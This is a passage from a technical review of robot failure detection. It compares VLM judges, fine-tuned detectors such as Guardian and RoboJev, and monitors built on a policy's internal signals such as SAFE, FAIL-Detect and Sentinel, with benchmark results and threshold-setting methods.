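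Cropping the images worked slightly better. A VLM first receives the instruction and four frames from the attempt, but not the outcome, and draws one rectangle around the area that should show whether the attempt succeeded. The system then crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, leaves images from moving cameras whole, and asks the judge the usual question.

With Gemini doing both jobs, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0015). But about half the net gain came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where the score rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Without that source, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 wrong, a difference that chance would produce more often (p ≈ 0.08). On assembly, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

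The gain also depends on the judge. When Gemini drew the rectangles and Gemma judged the cropped images, Gemma's average score rose from 0.768 to 0.787, but its score on SimplerEnv didn't change. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping (0.784), while enlarging the crop to the original image size gave only 0.774. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than enlarging the important area.

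These gains are small enough that ordinary changes in settings matter. Gemma scored 0.75 in the main comparison but 0.768 on uncropped images in the cropping experiment, where the researchers made the models' answers as repeatable as possible. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from cropping.

For the shelf job, a builder could skip the extra model call and crop the image around the shelf by hand, since the shelf doesn't move. The crop should be wide enough to include the floor, because if the mug falls, the clearest evidence of failure may be there.

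### Models from late 2026

Stronger general models than FailBench's are now available. Chen tested four newer ones, giving each four frames from one camera. One set of recordings came from inexpensive SO-101 robot arms, and the other from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera position.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 (268 attempts) | Balanced accuracy, other laboratories (459 attempts) |
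|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 74% |

The SO-101 recordings come from ArmnetBench. On ArmnetBench recordings, no model scored above 0.78 in FailBench's main comparison or above 0.83 in its cropping experiment. Some of the improvement is probably real, but FailBench used only attempts by the most successful of seven policies, whereas Chen used attempts by all seven. Weaker policies may fail in ways that are easier to judge, such as never touching the object.

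The other set also overlaps with FailBench, but the newer models do not look better there. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's selection from that source, while the newer models scored 0.74 to 0.79 on Chen's larger selection. No general model was tested in both studies, so neither comparison cleanly measures progress.

Chen's 50% threshold also affects these scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each ranked the success above the failure in 86% of random pairs, but Claude's balanced accuracy was four points lower. A different threshold would probably close most of that gap.

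Chen also collected 200 public videos from robot hobbyists and researchers, and one person labelled them. In 65, that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. The four models correctly judged 93% to 94% of the remaining 135. A robot's own cameras will also produce unclear views, so a builder should allow the judge to answer "can't tell" and have the robot look again when it does.

In *ACE-Brain-0.7*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with their own much smaller model, ACE-Brain-0.7, whose training data included 3.7 million questions about task progress. On questions about whether a step was complete, ACE-Brain-0.7 scored 78%, Opus 75% and Astra 74%. The three were also close on frames from LADDER, with balanced accuracies of 79% for ACE-Brain-0.7, 78% for Astra and 77% for Opus.

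Identifying which phase of a failed attempt contained the mistake was harder. ACE-Brain-0.7 was right 49% of the time, Astra 39% and Opus 38%. In one example, both larger models chose the phase in which the failure became visible, just after the phase that caused it. A planner that relied on this answer could repeat the wrong subtask.

Estimating progress is also difficult. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics-ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. It was better at identifying when a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. That is accurate enough for deciding when to check a mug, but pouring for an extra second could overfill it.

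### Do judges lean towards success?

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges tend to predict success when the evidence is ambiguous. In the reasoning they read, Gemma often identified a problem and then accepted the attempt anyway. It seemed to presume success unless failure was proven. After one failed stacking attempt, for example, it checked for any reason to believe the robot had failed and found none.

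The evidence for this is thin. The researchers read a small share of the errors, followed no fixed protocol, and took most of the examples from Gemma. They say the reading does not support statistical claims. On the 30 recordings that contain only failures, Gemma correctly rejected 73% and Gemini 40%, so any lean towards success may be stronger in Gemini, whose reasoning they did not analyse. By contrast, two of the purpose-built detectors label almost everything a failure.

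Gemma also wrote more when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters of reasoning compared with 1,464 when it was right. So its errors don't come from reasoning less about hard cases than easy ones. More reasoning may still help, because a hard case could cause both a long answer and a wrong one. A proper test would give the same model different amounts of time to reason about the same attempts.

*ACE-Brain-0.7* gives some evidence that models are biased towards judging a step complete. When models had to choose the next step in videos of people cooking, the wrong answers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 fell among the three steps after the correct one about 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance. A model that skips ahead has probably treated an unfinished step as finished. The ACE-Brain-0.7 model also skipped ahead, and it was clearly biased towards answering "yes". On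 100 questions about robot attempts, it answered "yes" 84% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only 58%. When the correct answer was "no", it was right 31% of the time, compared with 69% for Astra and 79% for Opus.

However, *LADDER* found a strong lean in the other direction. Its researchers showed models 562 frames from simulated jobs and asked whether a subtask was finished. Nearly all the models were better at recognising unfinished subtasks than finished ones. Here are five of them, with the earlier formulas applied to a job of ten subtasks, using a skill that works 80% of the time:

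| Model | Finished subtasks accepted ($a$) | Unfinished subtasks accepted ($f$) | Job done, unlimited retries | Job done, at most three attempts per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 54% | 2% | 90% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59% | 3% | 87% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 12% | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 14% | 63% | 32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76% | 15% | 61% | 38% |

The difference between the studies may come from what the models saw. A FailBench recording usually shows the robot reaching for the object and carrying out most of the task, which could make success seem likely. A LADDER frame shows only one moment. The questions and the robots also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as having one model judge the same attempts from the full recording and, separately, from the final frame.

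All five models in the table have a balanced accuracy between 0.76 and 0.81, but robots using them as judges would perform very differently. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 is the best choice if the robot can keep trying, and the worst if it must give up after three attempts. Its advantage depends on its false-acceptance rate, which LADDER could measure only roughly. If the true rate were 4.5%, the upper end of the 95% interval, the chance of finishing the job with unlimited retries would fall from 90% to 81%.

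## Choosing a detector trained on robot failures

General models may misjudge robots partly because their training data contains few robot failures. Researchers mostly publish recordings of successful demonstrations, and Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues suspect in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) that this biases VLMs towards judging that a robot has succeeded. A builder can try to correct the bias by fine-tuning a VLM, or continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuned detectors usually do well on the robots and tasks they were trained on, but there is much less evidence that they beat general models on other robots and tasks.

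To make one, researchers collect failed attempts or construct them from recordings of successes, label each attempt, and train the model to produce the label from the images and the instruction. The finished detector can write a verdict, give a progress score, or give a probability. For a probability, the software reads the model's internal scores $z$ for the two possible answers "true" and "false":

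$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{false}}/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Developers set it so that, for example, about 80% of the attempts rated 80% likely to have succeeded did succeed. Chen's RoboJev uses essentially this formula, with $T = 0.9$.

### Where the failures come from

The traces that Navasardyan and colleagues warn about depend on how researchers obtained the failures. The last column below lists plausible clues, but few studies have tested whether models use them.

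| Source of failures | Example | Clue a model could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | A policy tries to pick up a plate and misses | The length of the recording, or the look of one laboratory |
| Staged mistakes | A person steers the gripper past an object on purpose | Exaggerated errors that look alike |
| Perturbed movements | In a simulator, the gripper reaches the object but doesn't close | A few fixed kinds of error |
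| Mismatched instructions | A video of a robot lifting a red block, with the instruction "lift the blue block" | Competent movement in every video, or odd wording in the invented instructions |
| Shortened recordings | A successful video that stops halfway | An ending in mid-movement |

Real failures are the most relevant training data, but they too can be mostly of one type. In FailBench's sample of bin-to-bin attempts, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts.

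Mismatched instructions are the easiest failure examples to produce, because they require only existing recordings of successes. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) paired simulated recordings with wrong instructions of the same type as the correct ones, such as "rotate the red block left" when the robot rotates it right. They fine-tuned a small VLM, attached three small classifiers to different layers of it, and combined all the answers by vote. In the simulator that supplied the training data, the detector was correct about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the best general model they tested.

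It also detected 89% of 400 failures from another simulator, most of them physical mistakes such as dropped objects. The researchers conclude that learning to match movements to instructions also helps a model detect physical mistakes. But that test contained no successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. On real recordings, the same detector answered "failure" for about 92% of failures and 68% of successes (calculated from the reported precision and recall with two cameras). Some of the 89% may therefore come from a tendency to answer "failure" in unfamiliar settings. Retraining the classifiers on real recordings raised their accuracy on such recordings to between 71% and 74%, about the same as an untuned general model.

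Mixing failures from different sources can create a clue that none of them has alone. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Their 45,072 training examples included real failures from one robot platform and successful demonstrations from many others. They turned some of the demonstrations into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. This reduced the average error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.89 points to 0.67.

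When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model without the constructed failures, its error barely changed on the platform with real failures. But its error across the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, which was worse than the same model's 1.03 without fine-tuning. They attribute this to the narrow coverage of the real failures. A more specific explanation is that every training video from any other robot now showed a success, so the model could learn to give those robots a high score whatever happened. A detector could learn the same shortcut if its builder combines failures from one robot with public demonstrations from others.

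RoboReward's scores were good enough to train a real robot on two new tasks. With 20 trials each, success rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person judged the attempts instead, success reached 75% and 90%. Deciding whether to move on to the next subtask requires a stricter reading of the score, though. A 4 means the attempt missed one minor requirement, so only a 5 should count as done. The average error doesn't show how often the model gives a 5 to an attempt that deserves a 4.

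Sudhakar and colleagues have the best remedy for misleading clues. They ran the same policy repeatedly from the same starting arrangement until they had both successes and failures, then trained a VLM to choose which of two images showed more progress. The robot, camera and objects are the same in both images, so the model can't use them to choose. On simulated kitchen tasks, it chose correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3. A version trained only on successes reached 88.6% overall, but its accuracy on pairs of a success and a failure was 26% lower than the full version's.

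The researchers used this model to choose between possible movements before the robot made them. A second model predicted what each would look like. Out of 50 real trials per task, successes rose from 23 to 32 for stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 for picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 for putting the brick in a bowl. Predicting the outcomes took about 25 seconds per decision. To judge completion instead, the model would need something to compare the result with, such as a picture of the mug on the shelf, and nobody has reported how well that works.

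### Guardian

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combines perturbed movements with mismatched instructions, and its developers also tested it in a working robot system. Its dataset has about 36,000 examples, half successes and half failures. About 31,000 are for training and the rest are for validation and testing.

For the simulated examples, the researchers took successful scripted movements for 52 tasks and altered one subtask so that the gripper failed to close, missed the object slightly, handled the wrong object, or left the right object in the wrong place or state. For the real examples, they kept the movements from recordings of successes and either changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had made no progress. Replacing the image makes the two images identical, whereas after a real failure the arm has usually moved or nudged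 something. This obvious clue may partly explain why Guardian detects 96% of "no progress" failures.

About a third of the training examples are plans rather than attempts. Some have the wrong object or destination, a missing subtask, or subtasks that are out of order or contradict each other. Guardian can therefore check a plan before the robot moves.

The researchers checked whether the constructed failures were realistic by running a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures from each. The mix of failure types was similar to that of the constructed failures. This suggests that the types of constructed failure are realistic, but it doesn't rule out visual clues like the identical images.

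Guardian is a fine-tuned version of InternVL3-8B, a general VLM with public weights. It takes images from one or more cameras before and after a subtask and processes each image separately, whereas earlier detectors joined the views into a single grid. With several cameras, processing the images separately raised accuracy on attempts from 74% to 83%.

Guardian also writes a short explanation before its verdict. A larger model, which had the correct answers, wrote the explanations for the training examples. Explaining raised accuracy on attempts from 80% to 83%, but a check took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.7. A version that trained on explanations but answered directly reached 81% with no added delay, and may be the better choice for a robot that checks many subtasks.

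The researchers tested Guardian on three sets of real recordings that were not in its training data. These figures average its accuracy on attempts and on plans, except for RoboVQA, which has no plans:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original InternVL3-8B) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
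| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Either source alone made the model worse on at least one test, but combining them improved it on all three. On attempts alone, Guardian beat GPT-4o on RoboFail (86% to 80%) and RoboVQA (85% to 79%) and tied it on UR5-Fail (77%).

#### What Guardian still misses

Across four test sets, two of them held-out parts of its own data, Guardian accepted 91% of successful attempts and 24% of failed ones. With these rates, unlimited retries and a skill that works 80% of the time, the earlier formula implies that a ten-subtask job is truly done about 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the lenient judge.

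But Guardian missed 39% of the failures in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state. If all of a job's failures are of this kind, the same calculation gives 36%, no better than the lenient judge. The shelf job comes fairly close to that, since its failures include a mug on the wrong shelf or lying on its side.

Most of the remaining errors seem to start with perception. A person read Guardian's explanations for 300 examples and looked for the first mistake behind each wrong verdict. In 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the test set, Guardian had described the images incorrectly. In the rest, it had reasoned badly from a correct description. This may be partly because the researchers fine-tuned only the language part of the model and left the image-processing part unchanged. RoboJev, RoboReward and I-FailSense do the same.

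#### Adding Guardian to a robot

Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, a system in which a language model plans and learned skills move the arm. Guardian checked the plan and then each subtask. If Guardian detected a failure, it gave the planner an explanation and the robot tried again, up to three times.

Across ten simulated tasks with 100 episodes each, the average success rate rose from 45% to 54%. The original InternVL3-8B, used as a verifier in the same way, reached 49%, so nearly half the gain came from having any verifier. The gains varied widely by task. Success rose from 54% to 75% at opening a top drawer, but only from 38% to 42% at lifting a toy duck.

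On a real arm, the robot put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the trials, a person moved the objects or swapped one for a wrong one while the robot was working. The totals for the three tasks are:

| Verifier | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, objects moved or swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Original InternVL3-8B | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
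| Fine-tuned, no explanations | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The second row shows how a poor detector can make a robot perform worse. When people disturbed the objects, there were many real failures to catch, and even the untuned model helped. In normal conditions, the robot did slightly worse with it on all three tasks. A drop from 34 to 28 could be chance, but it fits the earlier point that wrongly rejecting finished subtasks can lead the robot to undo them.

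Guardian's advantage over the untuned model is fairly clear in both columns. Its advantage over using no verifier is very clear in trials where people disturbed the objects, but borderline in normal conditions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from preventing false completions, because Guardian also corrected plans and the researchers didn't report its error rates during these trials.

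### RoboJev

RoboJev is a later and larger detector, with 27 billion parameters. Its 52,598 training records include 28,170 from a large collection of robot research data and 1,388 from ArmnetBench, which uses the same SO-101 arms as RoboJev's main test. Another 10,216 are videos from robot hobbyists and researchers that other AI models labelled. Chen kept one of these videos only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were both at least 90% confident of the same outcome, and discarded it if Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged it and disagreed. This should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes the videos that are hard to judge. RoboJev can still learn any mistake that the labelling models share.

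Chen fine-tuned a general model to produce RoboJev. Both models assessed each attempt from the same images, so the comparison below isolates the effect of fine-tuning. The figures are balanced accuracy, and the 268 attempts in the first row include the 80 in the second.

| Test | Attempts | Original model | RoboJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arms, new recording sessions | 268 | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Two SO-101 tasks missing from the robot training data | 80 | 91.3% | 92.5% |
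| Other laboratories and robots | 459 | 79.4% | 78.2% |

On the SO-101 arms, fine-tuning added about seven percentage points (95% interval 3 to 11), but on the two new tasks the gain came from a single attempt. Most of the benefit seems to come from tasks RoboJev was trained on, and there was no benefit on other robots. On 135 hobbyist and researcher videos with clear outcomes, RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, about the same as the large general models.

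RoboJev might have done worse on other robots if Chen hadn't penalized it, on part of the training data, for answers that differed from the original model's. A version trained without this penalty ranked a random success above a random failure on other robots 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the released version and 90% for the original model. Chen trained each version only once, so some of this difference may be luck.

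RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable on unfamiliar robots. The average gap between its predicted probability of success and the actual success rate grew from 3 percentage points to 15, and its predictions were often too low. A builder who kept the 50% threshold would probably get more missed completions, so the threshold needs resetting with labelled attempts from the new robot.

Chen inspected the test sets while developing RoboJev, so all its scores may be slightly too high. Nobody has yet reported using RoboJev to control a robot's next action.

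### Specialised detectors against the models they came from

RoboJev's failure to improve on other robots is not an isolated result. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with the general models that their developers had fine-tuned, using the same prompts and images. These are the average balanced accuracies on FailBench:

| Detector | Original model | Detector's score | Original model's score | Difference |
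|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 | −0.002 |
| I-FailSense (simulator-trained version) | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 | −0.003 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 | −0.040 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 | −0.057 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 | −0.088 |

All five detectors scored below the original models they were trained from, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Guardian effectively tied with its original model. I-FailSense and its original model were both close to guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose. RoboFAC answered "failure" to almost everything. RoboReward and ViFailback show the clearest losses, because their original models were reasonably good judges.

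RoboReward's loss to the original model is surprising, because it had clearly beaten that model on its developers' benchmark. On FailBench's sample from that benchmark, both models scored 0.710. The results probably differ because RoboReward measured how far a model's scores were from the correct ones, while FailBench tests only whether a model can tell if an attempt succeeded. A model can improve on the first measure by better distinguishing attempts that deserve a 2 from those that deserve a 3, without getting better at recognising a finished subtask.

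Guardian and the original model tied overall, but their scores differed widely between sources. Guardian scored 0.850 on BridgeDataV2-Fail, compared with 0.560 for the original model, and 0.742 on UR5-Fail, compared with 0.578. Navasardyan and colleagues count both as Guardian's home sources. On the remaining sources, Guardian averaged 0.596 and the original model 0.639.

However, Guardian trained on other examples from only the first of these two sources. Its developers recorded the second, UR5-Fail, only for testing, so Guardian's lead there suggests that its training transfers to another robot. Both sources consist of images from the start and end of an attempt, the format Guardian trained on, while all the other sources in FailBench supply video. Guardian may therefore do badly on the others partly because the format is unfamiliar. A simple test would be to give it only the first and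 last frames of those videos.

Some of the losses on FailBench may also come from the threshold between success and failure, as with Claude Opus 5.5 in the previous section, because fine-tuning can shift it. A shifted threshold probably doesn't explain RoboJev's result, since its ranking of attempts on other robots didn't improve either.

### When a specialised detector is worth having

Fine-tuning a detector makes the most sense when the robot, cameras and tasks will stay the same for a long time, as in a chemical laboratory, where the equipment is unusual and the procedures repeat. In simulated laboratories, the detector from *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) was right about 91% of the time, compared with 60% for a general model from the same family and 52% for GPT-5.4. When used as a live supervisor, it raised task success by 4 to 16 percentage points. The 91% was measured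 in environments that were also in the training data, so it supports fitting a detector to one site but not moving it to another.

The case for a detector trained on robot failures is weaker if a household robot will work in many different kitchens or if its tasks change often. The results from FailBench and RoboJev suggest starting with a good general model in those situations.

Even at a fixed site, a builder should first measure how well the best general model does. On the SO-101 arms, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% with no fine-tuning and fewer images, and RoboJev's lead of about two points could be due to chance. A better reason to choose RoboJev may be that it is practical to run: like Gemma, it can run on site, and it takes about a quarter of a second per verdict on one data-centre graphics processor. A thousand verdicts cost about 19 cents.

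Guardian took six hours to train on four such processors. Collecting and labelling useful failures takes more work than the training. For the shelf job, a builder could follow Sudhakar and colleagues and run the robot repeatedly from the same 30 or so starting arrangements, keeping both the successes and the failures. The failures should come from the policy the robot will use, since a new policy may fail in new ways.

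To show that such a detector transfers, a builder needs to compare it with the model it was fine-tuned from, on the same images, from a robot or site that supplied no training data. RoboJev's results show that new recordings from the old site are not enough. The test should include successes as well as failures, and report $a$ and $f$ separately for each kind of failure, because Guardian's weakness on placements is not visible in its average. If the detector passes, the next step is to run the robot with no verifier, with the original model, and with the fine-tuned one. The run with the original model is needed because, in Guardian's case, a general model provides part of the improvement that would otherwise have been credited to fine-tuning.

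## Detecting failure from the robot's own signals while it acts

A camera can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing or how much weight an arm is carrying, and it often can't show whether a peg has reached the bottom of its hole. But sensors in the gripper can measure the distance between its fingers, and sensors in the joints can measure how hard the motors are working. Some robots also have a force sensor in the wrist or a microphone. If a learned policy moves the arm, the numbers inside its network may change when an attempt is going wrong. These signals are available throughout the attempt, so the robot may detect a failure in time to correct it.

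### What each signal shows

Suppose the robot lifts the tin of tea, which is 60 mm wide and weighs 300 g. In another job, it pushes a peg into a hole 20 mm deep. The values below are illustrative and come from simple mechanics.

| Signal | Tin held | Tin missed or dropped | Peg fully in | Peg stuck partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper width | Stays near 60 mm during the lift | Falls to 0 mm | Stays the same | Usually stays the same |
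| Joint effort | About 1.8 N·m more at the shoulder, with the arm extended 60 cm | Same as for an empty arm | Rises at the bottom of the hole | Rises too early |
| Wrist force | About 3 N more downward pull | No extra pull | Rises sharply 20 mm after first contact | Rises sharply before 20 mm, often with a sideways push |
| Sound | Little | A clatter, if the tin falls | A click, if the part snaps into place | Scraping, or no click |
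| Policy's internal activity | Resembles earlier successes | May resemble earlier failures | Resembles earlier successes | May resemble earlier failures |

Each of these signals can be ambiguous. A gripper width of 60 mm could mean that the robot is holding a different tin of the same width. The extra effort at the shoulder may be too small to separate from friction. The wrist force is better evidence that the robot is carrying the tin, but it drops by 3 N on release whether the tin lands on the shelf or on the floor, so the robot still needs a camera to check where the tin went.

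For the peg, the sharp rise in force matters less than where it happens. A peg that jams 1 mm short produces about the same rise as one that reaches the bottom, but after 19 mm of travel instead of 20. Most arms can measure that difference. But if the peg slides 1 mm up between the fingers as the robot pushes, the arm travels the full 20 mm even though the peg has gone in only 19. As with the plug, a light pull afterwards helps if the part is supposed to lock in place.

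Force and sound play no part in the experiments below, so these experiments don't show how much either would add.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A failure detector raises an alarm when a signal exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from successful runs, so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level $\alpha$.

Suppose a builder records the largest sideways force during each of nine successful insertions. In order, the values in newtons are 6.1, 6.8, 7.0, 7.4, 7.9, 8.3, 9.0, 10.2 and 13.5. With $n$ successful runs, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

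$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the builder accepts false alarms in 20% of successful insertions, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$ and the threshold is 10.2 N. This works because the next successful insertion, under the same conditions, is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten runs. It goes above 10.2 N only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 20% chance.

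With a stricter limit of 10%, the threshold would be the highest value, 13.5 N. A limit of 5% would require at least 19 successful runs, because $k$ would be 10 and there are only nine values.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A peg that never touches the board produces no sideways force, so it never triggers the alarm. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, such as when the robot starts using a tighter peg. The 20% is an average over all the sets of nine runs the builder might have recorded. For any one set, there is about a 10% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 37%.

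The false-alarm rate also applies to each subtask separately, so if each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a job of ten subtasks that all succeed has a 40% chance of at least one.

### Reading a policy's hidden states

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses the hidden states of a VLA, which are the numbers its network computes on the way to choosing a movement. It works as follows:

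1. The researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each run as a success or failure. They don't have to mark when a failure began.
2. Whenever the VLA chooses movements, the monitor takes the hidden states from near the end of the network and reduces them to one list of numbers, $e_t$.
3. A small network $g$ converts each list into a single number, which a function $\sigma$ squeezes to between 0 and 1. The monitor adds up the results so far to get a failure score, $s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$. Training pushes this score up for failed runs and down for successful ones.
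4. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for each moment of the run, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds it.

The small network takes less than a minute to train and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

The researchers hoped that hidden states would reveal failure on new tasks too. In some simulated tests, the hidden states from failing runs of different tasks did cluster together. The monitor also raised an alarm in two simulated examples of an error that matters for false completions, in which a VLA missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement as if it were holding the object.

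The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one (guessing would give 50%). Across four simulated combinations of VLA and benchmark, SAFE averaged 81% to 82% on the tasks it was trained on and 77% to 78% on new ones. The best alternative on new tasks, which compared hidden states with stored examples of successes and failures, scored 74%.

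SAFE did much worse on a real arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and kept three tasks out of training. No monitor they tested scored above 64% on those three. They suggest that the real failures were too varied to share a pattern. The hidden states of successful and failed runs did not visibly separate.

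The false-alarm limit also did not hold reliably on new tasks. The researchers set thresholds using familiar tasks, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five test settings.

Anyone building such a monitor should also check that it isn't just measuring how long a run lasts. One simulator stopped each run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failures continue to the time limit, so run length alone would have separated successes from failures perfectly. The researchers avoided this by comparing scores at the same moment in every run of a task.

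### Learning only from successes

SAFE needs recordings of failures, but the robot may later fail in a way those recordings don't include. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs and raises an alarm when a new run differs too much from them.

They tried several ways of scoring how unusual a run is. The most consistent one trains a network $f$ on observations $O$ from successful demonstrations, where an observation combines image features with the robot's position. The network learns to turn these observations into random noise with a known distribution. During a new run, the monitor computes

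$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$$

When the observation is familiar, $\hat{Z}$ looks like ordinary noise and the score is moderate. The network tends to transform unfamiliar observations badly, which makes the score high.

The normal score can change during a run, so the threshold has to change too. Xu and colleagues average the scores of one group of successful runs to get a typical curve $\mu_t$. For each run in a second group, they find the largest deviation from this curve, relative to a width $w_t$ that can vary over time. Conformal prediction turns these largest deviations into a multiplier $h$, and the threshold is $\mu_t + h w_t$. Using each run's largest deviation makes the limit on false alarms apply to the whole run, however many times the monitor checks.

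The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use whichever score did best in each setting, so a builder who had to choose one score in advance would probably do a little worse.

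In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm during the run. On the real robot, the monitor was more sensitive to changes in the scene. When the robot started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or had to clean with a green towel after training on white and grey ones, some versions of the monitor flagged nearly every run as a failure. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but a household robot can't collect such runs for every new towel.

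The researchers point out that many successes in the changed scenes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. The small number of calibration runs was another weakness. For the spill task, the second group had 12 to 18 successes, but a 5% limit needs at least 19, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images. They suggest adding sound and touch.

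### Sentinel: two monitors for two kinds of failure

An earlier system, Sentinel, combined a fast check of the robot's movements with a slower check of its progress. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argued that some failing policies behave erratically while others steadily do the wrong thing, and that the two kinds of failure need different monitors.

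The fast check compares consecutive plans, which overlap because many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If one plan has the arm going left around an obstacle and the next has it going right, the policy may be failing. A single pair of plans could differ by chance, so the monitor samples many plans each time and measures how far apart the consecutive sets are. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

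This check can't detect a policy that consistently puts an object in the wrong place. To detect such errors, GPT-4o or Claude judged whether the robot was still on course, given a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable if the robot has stalled but too slow if it is about to knock something over.

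In simulated tests where most failures involved steady but wrong behaviour, the movement check alone caught 44% of them, while the combination caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. When two simulated robots had to close a box and most failures were erratic, the movement check caught 99% and GPT-4o caught 77%.

The clearest example is a small test in which a real robot had to push a chair:

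| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The movement check missed two of the ten failures and GPT-4o missed a different one, so together they caught all ten. Ten failures are too few to establish how often the combination would miss one.

The box experiment also shows that an unfamiliar scene is poor evidence of failure. When the researchers changed the box's size, three monitors that measured how unusual the scene looked raised a false alarm on every successful run, while the movement check did so on about 7% of them.

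### Clutter, new objects and longer jobs

Navasardyan and colleagues write that monitors based on hidden states lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They cite *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which tested SAFE under these conditions and developed a version that handles them better. However, *SAFECAST* doesn't report comparable results for an unchanged scene, so it doesn't show how far accuracy falls. The drop on new tasks in *SAFE* and the false alarms about unfamiliar towels are more direct evidence that changes reduce accuracy.

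SAFECAST keeps SAFE's design but changes the data. The researchers altered familiar situations, for example by adding a soft toy to the table or changing "place it in the bowl" to "drop it inside the bowl". They ran the VLA again in each one and used the new runs both to train the monitor and to set its threshold. On the real arm, this took just over 60 extra runs for each VLA.

They compared the monitors by F1 score, which here rewards catching failures and avoiding false alarms. These scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds:

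| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always answering "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
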